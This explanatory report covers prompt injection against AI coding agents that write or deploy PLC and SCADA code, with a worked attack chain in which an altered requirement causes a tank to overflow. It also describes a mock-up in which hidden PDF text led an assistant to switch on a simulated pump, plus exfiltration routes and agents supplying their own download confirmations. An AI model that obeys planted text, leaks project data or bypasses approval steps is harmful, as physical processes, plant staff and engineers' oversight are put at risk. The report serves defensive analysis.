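# Prompt injection risks in code-generating agents connected to industrial control systems

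## Control programs, coding agents and prompt injection

An industrial control system consists of the computers, networks and devices that monitor and run a physical process, such as a pumping station or a production line. Some engineers now use AI agents to help write programs for these systems. These agents are language models that work in a loop, calling software tools and reading the results until they finish a task. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text the agent will read, such as a requirements file, and the agent acts on them as if its user had given them. The result may be a leaked document or, if the agent writes control code, a machine that behaves differently from what its engineers intended.

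*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists prompt injection among the risks of bringing AI into operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or change physical processes. The entry is based on analysis and cites no incident. Researchers have mostly studied prompt injection in ordinary software, so a central question is how far their findings apply to industrial plants.

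### The scan cycle

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and sets actuators such as valves and motors. Each pass is called a scan cycle. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a paper on proving properties of PLC programs, divides the cycle into four steps. The controller first copies all its sensor readings into memory, where they stay fixed for the rest of the scan. It then runs the program in order, reading only from that copy and writing its results to a second area of memory. Next it sends those results to the output modules, which drive the actuators. Finally, it handles network traffic, runs diagnostics and resets a watchdog timer that confirms a healthy scan. A full cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

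The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines several languages for the program. Many plants use ladder diagrams, which look like relay wiring. Structured Text, which resembles the older language Pascal, is the natural fit for a language model because it is plain text. A few lines suffice to fill a tank:

```
(* Keep the tank between 20 and 80 percent *)
IF Level < 20.0 THEN
    Pump := TRUE;
ELSIF Level > 80.0 THEN
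    Pump := FALSE;
END_IF;

(* Alarm if the level stays above 90 percent for 5 seconds *)
HighTimer(IN := Level > 90.0, PT := T#5s);
HighAlarm := HighTimer.Q;
```

At 50 percent neither condition holds, so `Pump` keeps its value from the previous scan. The pump runs if the tank was filling and stays off if it was draining, so the same sensor reading can produce either output. The timer likewise counts across many scans before it raises the alarm. *Trace2ST* (2026), a paper on reconstructing PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs, concludes that nobody can recover such a program by matching current inputs to current outputs, because the outputs also depend on what the controller has stored.

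The lines between `(*` and `*)` are comments, which have no effect on the controller, but a coding agent reads them along with the rest of the file.

### Workstation, SCADA and safety system

Engineers write control programs on an engineering workstation and send them to the PLC. They call this transfer a "download", even though the program leaves their computer.

Operators use different software, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), to watch a process and change its values. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook, describes layouts in which a control center polls its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, displays the readings and sends back new set points (target values). The PLC runs the local process in the meantime. There are thus two ordinary ways to change what the tank does. An engineer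 can rewrite the `IF` statement at the workstation, or an operator can change the 80 percent limit from the SCADA screen if the program exposes it as a set point.

Some plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. It is often fully independent of the ordinary controller, so that a failure of one does not disable the other. However, NIST notes that some modern safety systems communicate with the control system and that vendors sell products that combine the two. Safety instrumented systems are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, which suggests that many smaller installations have none.

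The Purdue model is the customary way to sort this equipment into levels. The descriptions below follow CISA; the tank examples are illustrations.

| Level | What sits there | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump motor |
| 1 | Local controllers, including PLCs | The PLC running the fill program |
| 2 | Local supervision, including SCADA and operator screens | The operator's view of the tank |
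| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including historians (databases of past readings) | The record of past levels |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, purchasing, work orders |

CISA's version does not list the engineering workstation or the safety instrumented system. NIST's example SCADA layout puts engineering workstations in the control center, on the same local network as the operator screens and the historian, which would correspond to Level 2 or 3. A safety system operates next to the PLC, near the bottom of the hierarchy.

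NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighboring levels, so a computer on the business network should have no direct connection to a PLC. According to CISA, large language models are typically on the business side too, at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent that helps write control programs is different because its output is meant for Level 1.

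### How an agent works

According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats this loop until the task is complete. An engineer might, for example, ask an agent to add the high-level alarm to the fill program.

1. The agent software assembles one long text, the context. It holds the system instructions from the agent's developer, descriptions of the available tools, any project rule files, and the engineer's request.
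2. The model processes the context and produces a tool call, which is a structured piece of text requesting, say, the contents of the requirements file.
3. The surrounding software carries out the request. In the toolkit that Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* documents, it first checks the call against the tool's required format, then finds the tool and runs it.
4. The software adds the result to the context as a new message. If the tool failed, the error message goes in instead, so that the model can try another way.
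5. The model processes the whole context again, now longer, and produces the next call. It might write the new lines, then compile them, then correct a compiler error. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer without a tool call.

The model only emits text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or starting a compiler. After a few rounds, the context may contain far more text from files and tools than from the engineer. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of coding agents for ordinary software, lists three outside sources that developers routinely let in: public code repositories, downloaded rule files that set coding conventions, and data from external tools and services. It also notes that an agent inside a code editor may act with the same privileges as the editor. Some agents, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI,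 run directly on the user's machine (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

Many agents find their outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in late 2024. Before MCP, each pairing of a model with a data source needed its own connector. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security, describes how the protocol works. The host is the application the user sees, such as a code editor. It contains a client, which maintains connections to MCP servers. These servers offer tools, which can take actions, and "resources", such as log files, which the model can only read. When the model emits a tool call, the host translates it into a standard message, may ask the user to approve it, and passes it to the server.

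The host is therefore the only place where a policy can stop an action. Gaire and colleagues report that human approval is the main and often the only defense there. The server also supplies the tool descriptions that the model processes, so a malicious server can influence the model before anyone uses its tools.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the application (direct injection) or place it in content that the model reads for its task (indirect injection). Indirect injection requires no access to the application. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the standard example in his December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A job applicant hides a sentence in a CV, and the recruiter's screening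 model follows it and approves the candidate.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form, at a time when researchers generally assumed that the attacker was the user. They demonstrated it on ordinary software, including Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and identified imported code as a place to hide an injection. The models they attacked are long out of date, so the demonstrations do not show how often a current model would comply. Their explanation of the cause has aged better. They argued that when an application feeds retrieved text to a model, processing that text resembles running a stranger's program.

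Why the model cannot simply ignore such text becomes clearer from David C's comparison with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and careless software runs it. There is a complete remedy. The software sends its command and the user's entry to the database separately, and the database engine then never interprets the entry as a command. A language model has no such second channel. It turns the entire context into a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far:

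p(next token | system instructions, request, files, tool results)

Everything to the right of the bar enters the same calculation. Agent software can mark which passages came from the user and which from a file, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. But the marks are part of the text that the model processes, and the training shifts probabilities without ruling anything out. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a program with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone who has few. This argument from how models work establishes that nothing inside the model enforces a boundary, but not how often an attack will succeed.

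Malicious instructions are harder to recognize in control engineering because the agent's legitimate inputs also contain instructions. An instruction in a CV is suspicious because CVs don't normally contain any, whereas a requirements file consists of them. The agent should obey a requirement such as "The pump shall stop at 80 percent", and a planted requirement can have the same grammar. The difference is who wrote the sentence and with what authority, which the text may not show. The useful category is therefore untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that someone other than its authorized user could have written or altered.

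Liu and colleagues formally define a successful attack on a coding editor. A user gives the agent a task that involves a codebase and external resources. The attacker embeds a malicious instruction in those resources, and the attack succeeds if the agent runs an unauthorized terminal command while completing the task. This definition is too narrow for control work, because an attacker can also succeed by getting the agent to write a different number into the fill program, without running any unauthorized command.

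### Other failures that look the same

If the finished program stops the pump at the wrong level, prompt injection is one of several possible causes, and the faulty line may look identical in each case.

The model may simply have made a mistake. A hallucination is a plausible but false output that nobody planted, such as a limit that isn't in any document. Gaire and colleagues class hallucinations as safety hazards and injection as a security threat, but acknowledge that the distinction is less clear in practice because either can cause the other.

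In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's restrictions, often by wrapping a forbidden request in an invented scenario, whereas in indirect injection the user is the victim. Direct injection is closer to jailbreaking because the user types the attack in both cases. The usual distinction is that a jailbreak targets limits the model learned in training, while direct injection targets the instructions of the particular application.

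A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker has trained into the model. It needs no planted text in the project other than whatever triggers it, and it stays in the model from one project to the next. Greshake and colleagues saw similarities to indirect injection, but noted that injection requires less skill and money, and almost no control over the model.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs a record of what entered the context. Removing the suspect text and rerunning the task is a reasonable test, but one rerun proves little because a model's output is usually partly random.

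### What differs from office software

Some of what makes injection worrying applies to any coding agent. Three features of control systems change the stakes.

A control program acts on the physical world, so it can cause damage, such as a spill, that restoring a backup does not undo. NIST ranks human safety first among the concerns in OT, followed by protection of the process, whereas office IT security is mainly about protecting data. A safety instrumented system may limit the damage where one exists, but it responds only to thresholds its designers chose in advance.

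According to NIST, OT components also last 10 to 15 years or more, compared with three to five years for office components. Operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and older devices may lack error logging or password protection. A faulty program can therefore stay in service for a long time, and correcting it may have to wait for a planned outage.

Finally, a fault may show only in plant states that rarely occur. The alarm lines in the fill program have no visible effect until the level passes 90 percent, which might not happen for years. Honest mistakes already go unnoticed in this way. Dantas and colleagues recount that a verification tool at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found latent safety violations that manual review had missed in the interlock system of a working accelerator.

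*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example from programs that language models wrote, which were run in software, not on industrial equipment. A model wrote a routine to shift four stored bits along by one place, but it assigned them in the wrong order, so a new value overwrote all four. The program compiled, gave wrong outputs in scans 12 and 13, and matched the correct version again after a reset in scan 14. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs in one part of the study. Nobody had planted those errors, but an attacker who could choose the conditions that trigger a fault would have good reason to choose rare ones.

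## How text in a project file can reach a running controller

An attacker who wants to change a control program does not need access to the controller. If an agent reads text the attacker wrote, an engineer may load the resulting code onto the controller. The case for this threat rests mainly on analysis. Some researchers have described how industrial agents take in documents, and others have attacked coding agents for ordinary software. Combining their work gives a chain of steps, and the attack can fail at any of them.

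### Entry points and who can write to them

In the process industries, work often starts from a control narrative, a prose description of what the automation should do. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun et al., 2025) describes a system from the automation company ABB that turns these narratives into control logic. According to the paper, specialized engineering contractors write the narratives for the plant's owner, as Word or PDF files of 5 to more than 500 pages. They avoid tying the text to one control system so that the owner can use it to invite bids from several vendors. A narrative may therefore pass through three or more organizations before an agent opens it. Anyone in those organizations, or an intruder in their email or shared folders, could alter a sentence. Narratives can also be inexact and inconsistent, which makes an altered number harder to notice.

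Signal lists are another source of text that can reach the agent. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an agent at the German research institute Fraunhofer that programs a Mitsubishi PLC. At the start of a project, the engineer supplies a list of the plant's inputs and outputs with a description of each signal, the table of device labels, and the programs already running. The software splits this material into passages and retrieves the ones that resemble the engineer's request. A signal description written years ago can therefore end up in the agent's context alongside the current task.

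Some of the text in a project file may come from the controller itself. According to Process Online's *The Evil PLC*, engineering workstations and PLCs exchange project names, program names and symbol data along with the program. The security company Claroty used a tampered PLC to attack the workstation of an engineer who retrieved its program. MITRE's *TID-309* records this attack as a proof of concept. The attack exploited flaws in engineering software and did not involve a language model. But if an agent reads the project and program names, a person who has tampered with one controller could use those names to influence the agent that programs the others.

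The entry points are better documented for general coding agents. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used products. All eight loaded rules files from the project folder, seven of them without notifying the user. Three always included a list of the project's files and folders in the prompt, so a file name alone could carry an injection even if nobody opened the file. The paper also compares how much access an attacker needs. Controlling the whole project folder requires a lot of access, while slipping in one file through a third-party module requires less. An attacker who writes a web page needs no access to the user's machine but has to wait for the agent to fetch the page.

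Finally, every tool sends text back to the agent. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalog of threats to the Model Context Protocol, lists these results among the texts an attacker can use to influence an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies give the same warning in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and add that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. In office IT, system telemetry closely resembles alarm text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Pasquini and colleagues planted text in such telemetry and subverted agents that manage IT operations, while evading three detection tools.

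The table applies these findings to control engineering. Its entries are inferences about typical projects.

| Entry point | Who could write to it | How it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Customer requirements | The owner's staff; anyone with access to the shared file | The engineer names the file in the task |
| Contractor documents | Contractors, subcontractors, anyone who forwards the file | The engineer attaches it, or a search retrieves it |
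| Code comments | Every past maintainer; suppliers of reused code | The agent opens the program |
| Library documentation | Vendors, open-source maintainers | The agent looks up a function |
| Tag and alarm descriptions | Designers, integrators, staff who configure the SCADA system | A search retrieves them by tag name |
| Agent rules files | Anyone who can write to the project folder; authors of downloaded templates | Automatically, in many products |
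| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment on the page | The agent searches or fetches |
| Tool results | The tool's operator; anyone who can write to the data it returns | After each tool call |

Bad control code can also come from sources outside a project's own files. In *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, An, Liu and colleagues use poisoned code samples to plant a backdoor in PLC code generation. This attack requires different defenses than malicious text in project files does.

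### When the file is supposed to instruct

Text in a requirements file can specify the product, for example the level at which a pump stops, or it can tell the agent how to act, for example which files to open, where to send them or what to leave out of its report. A legitimate requirements file consists almost entirely of specifications, so a filter or an attentive reader has some chance of noticing an instruction to the agent. Rules files are harder to screen this way because they consist of such instructions, and an added one does not look strange.

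A false specification can mislead an agent without containing a command. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) uses the title phrase for attacks that steer an agent with false, biased or incomplete information. Defenses that look for hidden commands miss these attacks, and wording alone is generally not enough to tell true claims from false ones. Schlichtkrull's examples concern assistants that read the web, but the argument applies easily to a specification that gives the wrong stop level for a pump.

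Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, draw a related distinction in symbols. Let I be the instructions from the developer and the user. Let T be trusted data, such as the author's name that a website attaches to a comment, and U untrusted data, such as the comment's text. The attacker can only add some text A to U. If M is the model's response, there are two ways to succeed:

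- Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)
- Data injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

An instruction injection makes the model carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's, while a data injection leaves the task unchanged but makes the model treat the attacker's text as a trusted fact. Choi and colleagues demonstrated data injection on coding agents by making an outsider's comment appear to come from a project's maintainer. The industrial equivalent would be a passage in a project file that the model mistakes for an approved revision.

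An altered requirement can take effect without either kind of misreading. When an engineer asks an agent to implement a requirements file, the request turns the file's contents into instructions, which moves the file into I in the notation above. A model that followed the engineer perfectly would therefore still write the wrong number.

Even a harmless-looking request that someone might plausibly make can lead a model to write insecure code. *Usability as a Weapon* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied outsiders who can file feature requests but have no permission to change a project's code. The researchers took programming tasks that a model had solved securely and added a request for a new feature, for simpler or faster code, or for more flexibility. The models often produced working code that had lost its protection, although the first two kinds of request were compatible with a secure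 solution. Li and colleagues attribute this to the request being explicit while the security practice is usually unwritten. Control engineering has unwritten practices too, such as stopping a pump when its level sensor fails. A request for simpler logic or fewer nuisance stops might therefore have a similar effect, but the study used programs in Python, C and JavaScript and did not test this.

Injected text also helps an attacker more when it is relevant to the task. In experiments on web-browsing agents, *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) found that for simple aims, such as inserting false reasoning, the injected text often only had to be about the same subject as the task. A false requirement in a project file is already about that subject.

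Schlichtkrull proposes checking a claim against outside evidence and weighing the reliability of its source. Plants often have such evidence in equipment drawings and earlier revisions of the document containing the claim. In the following example, the outcome depends on whether anyone consults it.

### Altered code: a tank that overflows at 92 percent

Suppose a tank overflows when its level reaches 92 percent of the sensor's range, and the approved requirement is that the fill pump must stop at 85 percent. Someone with access to the contractor's shared folder changes the 85 to 97. This example is hypothetical, but limits of this kind do reach control code from prose. Koziolek and colleagues reproduce a sample narrative that allows acid to flow into a reactor only while the level is between 20 and 90 percent.

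The correct program contains these lines:

```
IF Level >= 85.0 THEN
    Pump := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The altered requirement leads to the same lines with a different number. It travels as follows.

1. **File.** The engineer asks the agent to implement the new revision. The altered sentence uses the right tag names and contains nothing addressed to an agent.
2. **Context.** The software selects the passage about the tank. *Spec2Control* can optionally have a model summarize each passage first, which often shortens it by more than half. A summary would probably keep the stop level, but it could drop a nearby sentence about the overflow.
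3. **Code.** The model copies the limit into the program. *Spec2Control* adds set points and alarm levels in a separate step, then uses another model call to check that the result is well formed and complete. A limit of 97 percent is both. The system also consults the engineer when its confidence is low, but a clear number gives it no reason to.
4. **Compilation and tests.** The compiler accepts 97 as readily as 85. If the agent derives its tests from the same requirement, they confirm that the pump stops at 97, and a simulator in which the level can rise to 100 percent agrees. The verification gate in *SemaPLC* (2026), which accepts a candidate program or triggers a repair, would have the same blind spot if its evidence came from the altered text.
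5. **Review.** An engineer who compares the program with the requirement finds that they match.
6. **Download.** In Kersting and Benndorf's prototype, the engineer must explicitly confirm deployment to the PLC. The confirmation shows that the engineer meant to load this program, and reveals nothing about where the 97 came from.

Nothing visible happens until the tank next fills past 85 percent. The pump then keeps running, and the tank overflows at 92 percent. The overflow holds the level there, so the reading never reaches 97 percent and this part of the program never stops the pump. An alarm at 90 percent would warn an operator. A separate high-level switch or a safety instrumented system could stop the pump, unless its threshold also came from the altered document.

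The spill can occur only if the attacker can alter the file, the agent reads the altered version, and the model puts the changed number in the program. It also requires that testing and review miss the change, that someone download the program, and that no other protection stop the spill in time. Engineers can best prevent this just before the download, by comparing each safety-critical limit with a source the attacker could not also have changed. The tank drawing would work here, and the last signed revision might too, although a change from 85 to 97 could pass for an intended update.

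Restricting the agent's tools would not stop this attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that fix their list of tool calls before they read any untrusted content. Injected text cannot add a call to that list, but it can change what a planned call contains. Here the plan already includes writing the fill program, so injected text could still change that program.

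Planted text can also give the agent instructions, which can change more of the code than a single number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that outside documentation could cause a coding agent to write insecure code or import a malicious package. Even if the agent only adds a reference to the package, the user may download it when compilation fails. A reference to an unfamiliar library of control functions might work the same way.

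### Leaked project data

An agent may need the signal list, the existing logic and perhaps the network layout to write a control program. CISA and its partners class such engineering configuration data as highly valuable to attackers, and note that it stays valuable. Unlike a pressure reading, which soon goes out of date, a logic diagram may remain accurate for as long as the plant's controllers stay in service.

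Unlike the tank case, this outcome usually requires an instruction to the agent, because no legitimate specification for a pump calls for sending files elsewhere. The agent must read both the planted text and the valuable data, and the model must follow the instruction. The agent also needs a way to send the data out, such as a web request, a commit to a remote code repository or a message sent through a tool. Finally, the agent must either act without asking a person for approval or make a request that fails to alert the user.

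Each action may look harmless by itself. Shen and colleagues describe chains in which one harmless tool reads data and another sends it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a hijacked agent could put the web request in the code it writes, which delays the leak until someone runs that code. On an engineering workstation, the request would more likely be in a helper script than in the PLC program.

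The most reliable way to break the chain is to block the agent's outbound connections. An agent on a computer with no outside connection cannot send anything to an attacker, whatever it has read. But many agents use a model hosted by another company, so they need at least one connection, and the risk depends on which other destinations they can reach. Keeping the agent off the control network does not stop it from leaking project files, which are valuable in themselves. A leak can also help an attacker get altered code into the plant, because someone who knows its tag names and real limits can write a much more convincing false requirement.

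### A direct command to live equipment

If an agent can change values in a SCADA system, planted text can reach the equipment without a new program or a download. In July 2025 a blogger on OT security tested this on a mock-up, described in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025). An open-source MCP server connected the chat assistant Claude to simple software that imitated a Siemens SCADA system. When the user asked for a summary of a PDF, text hidden in the file led the assistant to also write a value that switched on a pump in the mock-up. No real pump ran, and the damaged machines in the post belong to an imagined scenario. *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a later experiment in which the same blogger placed the text on a web page, again with a SCADA application as the target.

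The PDF attack depended on three conditions: the same assistant handled both outside mail and plant controls, its SCADA tools could write values as well as read them, and the user had chosen to accept calls to those tools without being asked again.

In a real plant, the agent also needs a network route to the SCADA system or controller, and live control credentials, which are passwords, keys, certificates or open sessions that allow changes to a running system. The receiving system must then accept the command. A well-written control program may reject a set point outside a fixed range or refuse to start a pump while an interlock is active, but a harmful value can lie within the permitted range.

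Restricting write access is the obvious way to break this chain. The blogger recommends that agents be read-only by default, and ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organizations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Approval prompts offer weaker protection because people tire of them, and Shen and colleagues list this "consent fatigue" as a threat. Operators may also have little time to correct a mistake. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice.

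Withholding write access stops an agent from issuing commands, but it would not have protected the tank, because the engineer performed the download with their own credentials. If an agent does have write access, an attacker may not need to inject a malicious command. When the agent's task is to keep a process within limits, a false alarm message or tag description could lead it to take the wrong action while trying to carry out that task.

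### Repeated exposure

An injected instruction that rarely works may still be worth planting, because an agent can read the same project files many times. Let p be the probability that one exposure to attacker-written text achieves the attacker's aim, and n the number of exposures. If the exposures are independent, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and 200 exposures, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. If only 1 in 20 successes passes review and is downloaded, the probability per exposure falls to 0.0005, and the total becomes 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 9.5 percent. These inputs are illustrative. Measured success rates for agents vary widely with the model and the attack.

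The independence assumption matters a great deal. The randomness in a model's output gives an attacker some benefit from repetition, but 200 readings of one sentence by one model are far from 200 separate trials. Whatever makes the sentence convincing or unconvincing is present every time. At the opposite extreme from independence, each planted text either always works on a given model or never does, and 1 text in 100 works. The average success rate is still 1 percent, but the totals are very different:

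| How the 200 exposures arise | Chance of at least one success, before review |
|---|---|
| 200 independent trials | 87% |
| 10 different texts, each read 20 times; a text always works or never does | 9.6% |
| 1 text, read 200 times; it always works or never does | 1% |

Real cases probably lie between these extremes. An attacker who can see the results, such as a contractor who receives the finished program, could also raise p by revising the text after each failure.

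The outcomes of successive reviews also depend on one another. If engineers investigate the first successful injection they catch and remove the planted text, the attacker gets only one chance to pass review, and the total falls from 9.5 percent to about 4.3 percent (0.87 × 0.05). If they correct the code but leave the text in place, the exposures continue. A reviewer who missed a change once may also miss it again.

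For the altered tank requirement, p = 0.01 is too low. The agent is supposed to implement what the file specifies, so p could be close to 1 and a single exposure could be enough. Review would then have to provide nearly all the protection. If 1 in 20 such changes passed review, one altered requirement would have about a 5 percent chance of reaching the controller. Reviewers who check the code only against the altered file would let through far more.

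## What current engineering tools allow an agent to do

In the tank example, an engineer loaded the altered program onto the PLC. Some current tools let an agent load the program itself. Others only let it edit the project, and a few makers do not publish what their tools allow an agent to do.

Product documentation is good evidence of the authority an agent can have, because an agent can call any download tool that a connector offers. It does not show how plants configure these products, how many plants use them, or whether planted text would cause an agent to misuse them. A product may also have functions that its public pages omit, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a function does not exist.

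### Agents from Siemens and Beckhoff

Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026. The agent works inside TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program and configure Siemens controllers. According to Siemens, it reads the project's blocks, data structures and parameters, splits a task into steps and carries them out. It then checks its results against the project's requirements before presenting them for review. More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot.

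Eigen also accepts material from outside the project. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* lists electrical design files, spreadsheets of devices and plain-language descriptions of a machine as inputs. The agent can use these to add devices, configure their connections and generate PLC tags. Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, a third-party blog post, adds that engineers can upload specifications, and that Siemens offers a sample prompt for generating ladder logic from a PDF process description. A false stop level in such a file could enter the code and pass Eigen's self-check, just as one passed the tests in the tank example.

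On its product page, Siemens describes functions for PLC code, operator screens, drives, hardware and networks. It does not mention downloads to a controller, changes to live values or stored controller passwords. Siemens says that engineers review the output, but does not say whether the agent changes the project before or after that review. If the agent changes it before, an engineer who is interrupted partway through the review could later download unreviewed changes to the controller.

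Beckhoff's TwinCAT software turns an industrial computer into a PLC and includes the environment for programming it. Its AI tool, TwinCAT CoAgent, suggests control code, input and output settings, and operator screens. In *TwinCAT CoAgent Accelerates Automation Programming with Built-In AI Tools* (2026), Beckhoff states that engineers review and approve every AI-generated result before the software applies it.

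CoAgent is an MCP client that connects to Beckhoff's own MCP servers. Customers can add servers for internal documentation, purchasing systems or maintenance records, and each one is another possible source of untrusted content. Beckhoff's approval rule covers results, but the company does not state whether it also covers calls to a customer's server. An agent might therefore leak project data through such a call without producing a result for anyone to approve. However, customers can run CoAgent with a local model on an isolated network, which removes the outside connection that most agents need.

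A second product, CoAgent for Operations, is due to use live process values and log files to help operators run and troubleshoot machines. Beckhoff has not said whether it will be able to change the process values.

### CODESYS

Several manufacturers, including WAGO, sell controllers that run programs written in the CODESYS development software. On April 28, 2026, the CODESYS company released an MCP server that lets assistants such as Claude work on CODESYS projects. According to the company's white paper *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, the first release could read a project, write Structured Text, manage libraries and check for compiler errors. Changes made through the server took effect in the project immediately. Because the software offers only limited ways to undo them, the company strongly recommends version control. Tools for live controllers were planned but not yet available.

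By late November, CODESYS's *MCP Tools and Resources* documented tools that let an agent operate a controller. One tool logs in to the controller, compiling and downloading the project if necessary. Others start, stop or reset the application, and one type of reset deletes the application from the controller. An agent can also write a variable's value or force it, which means holding it at a chosen value regardless of what the program calculates. A forced value stays in place after the session ends. If an agent forced a tank's pump on, even a correct stop condition in the program would not turn it off. Another tool runs a single scan cycle, and CODESYS warns that this may cause a machine to move.

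It is unclear which users have these tools. In late November the CODESYS release list still showed version 1.1.0.0, from July, as the latest, and the release notes for that version do not mention the tools. Still, in about seven months the documented tools went from letting an agent edit text to letting it change live equipment. A plant that assessed the server in April would need to assess it again.

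Version 1.1.0.0 added two useful controls. Users can disable individual tools, although the server allows nearly all of them by default. The server also logs every call with its parameters, so an investigator could establish what an agent did, but not which text led the agent to do it.

For live equipment, CODESYS recommends a setting called Confirmed Online Mode. When it is on, the six tools that start, stop, reset or step the application, write or force values, and log out do nothing and report an error. The setting does not block the tool that logs in and downloads a program, so an engineer should not rely on it alone to prevent a download. CODESYS does not state whether a downloaded program would run without the blocked start tool.

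### Independent connectors

Independent developers have also built connectors that give general-purpose assistants access to industrial engineering software. TiaCommander, which is not affiliated with Siemens, connects Claude, Copilot and several other assistants to TIA Portal. Version 3.42.0 has 19 tools with a total of 230 actions. An agent can use them to create and overwrite program blocks, change hardware settings, import alarm texts, compile the project and download it to a PLC.

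The agent can read live values from a running controller, but the documented actions do not include writing them. It can also enter values in a force table, which lists variables to hold at fixed values, but no listed action applies the table to the controller. A download can change live data indirectly, because it has an option to reset the values stored in data blocks.

TiaCommander can also store PLC passwords. It encrypts them, never displays them and uses them automatically when the agent connects to read live data, so the agent can use a password that it cannot see. However, the developers suggest that users either enter a password in a settings window or ask the assistant to store it. If a user asks the assistant, the password becomes part of the model's context, and if another company hosts the model, the password leaves the plant.

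The developers strongly recommend pairing TiaCommander with a separate connector that provides terminal access and file management across the whole computer. An agent with both can do far more than TiaCommander's 230 actions allow. It could read a planted file through the second connector, then use TiaCommander to download a program to a controller.

TcKit, an open-source connector for TwinCAT, lets an agent write code, build it, run tests, fix failures and rebuild without an engineer starting each round. The agent can also deploy a program to a running PLC and restart it. Both actions require a confirmation flag by default, and users can list controllers that TcKit must never touch. Version 0.3.0, current in June 2026, carries a warning that the software is not yet ready for production use.

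The 13 tools in wago-plc-mcp-server, a connector for WAGO controllers, manage the controller as a computer, including changing its network settings, rebooting it and updating its firmware. They cannot read or change the control program or process values. An agent could still interrupt a process with an ill-timed reboot, or switch on SSH, a remote login service that gives an intruder another way in. The connector holds the passwords for every controller it manages, and its developer demonstrated it on 16 controllers at once.

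The table compares the six products. "Not documented" means that the public documentation cited above does not settle the point.

| Product | Reads project | Edits code | Downloads | Writes live values | Holds credentials | Default approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent | Yes | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Engineer reviews output; timing not documented |
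| Beckhoff TwinCAT CoAgent | Yes | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Engineer approves each result |
| CODESYS MCP server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and forces them | Storage not documented; works through a controller login | No approval step documented for downloads |
| TiaCommander 3.42.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not documented; edits force tables | Yes, PLC passwords | Fixed sentence in the download call |
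| TcKit 0.3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Flag in the deploy and restart calls |
| wago-plc-mcp-server | No | No | No, but updates firmware | No, system settings only | Yes, PLC passwords | Assistant is expected to ask |

All three products that can download can also edit code, so a single agent using any of them could in principle carry the tank's false limit from the requirements file to the controller. Whether a person would have to intervene depends on the entries in the last column, which differ more than they appear to.

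### Confirmations an agent can supply itself

TcKit and TiaCommander both require confirmation before a download, but the confirmation is only a parameter that the model sets in the tool call. TcKit requires `confirmed=True`. TiaCommander requires a fixed sentence acknowledging that the action will modify the PLC. The model can copy that sentence word for word from the tool's description, which it needs in order to use the tool.

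These parameters stop careless calls that omit them, and they may prompt a model to check with the engineer first. But an agent that is following planted text can fill them in as easily as the controller's name. In version 0.2.0 of TcKit, users could also turn off the requirement for these parameters, though the developer advised doing so only on closed networks.

Protection can vary within one connector. The tool directory Glama lists a TwinCAT connector that requires a fixed phrase to restart the controller. *plc_download*, by Edge-JB, lists four parameters for the same connector's download tool, none of which is a confirmation. By default, the tool places the new program where the controller will load it at a restart. An unconfirmed download could therefore take effect days later, when someone restarts the machine for an unrelated reason.

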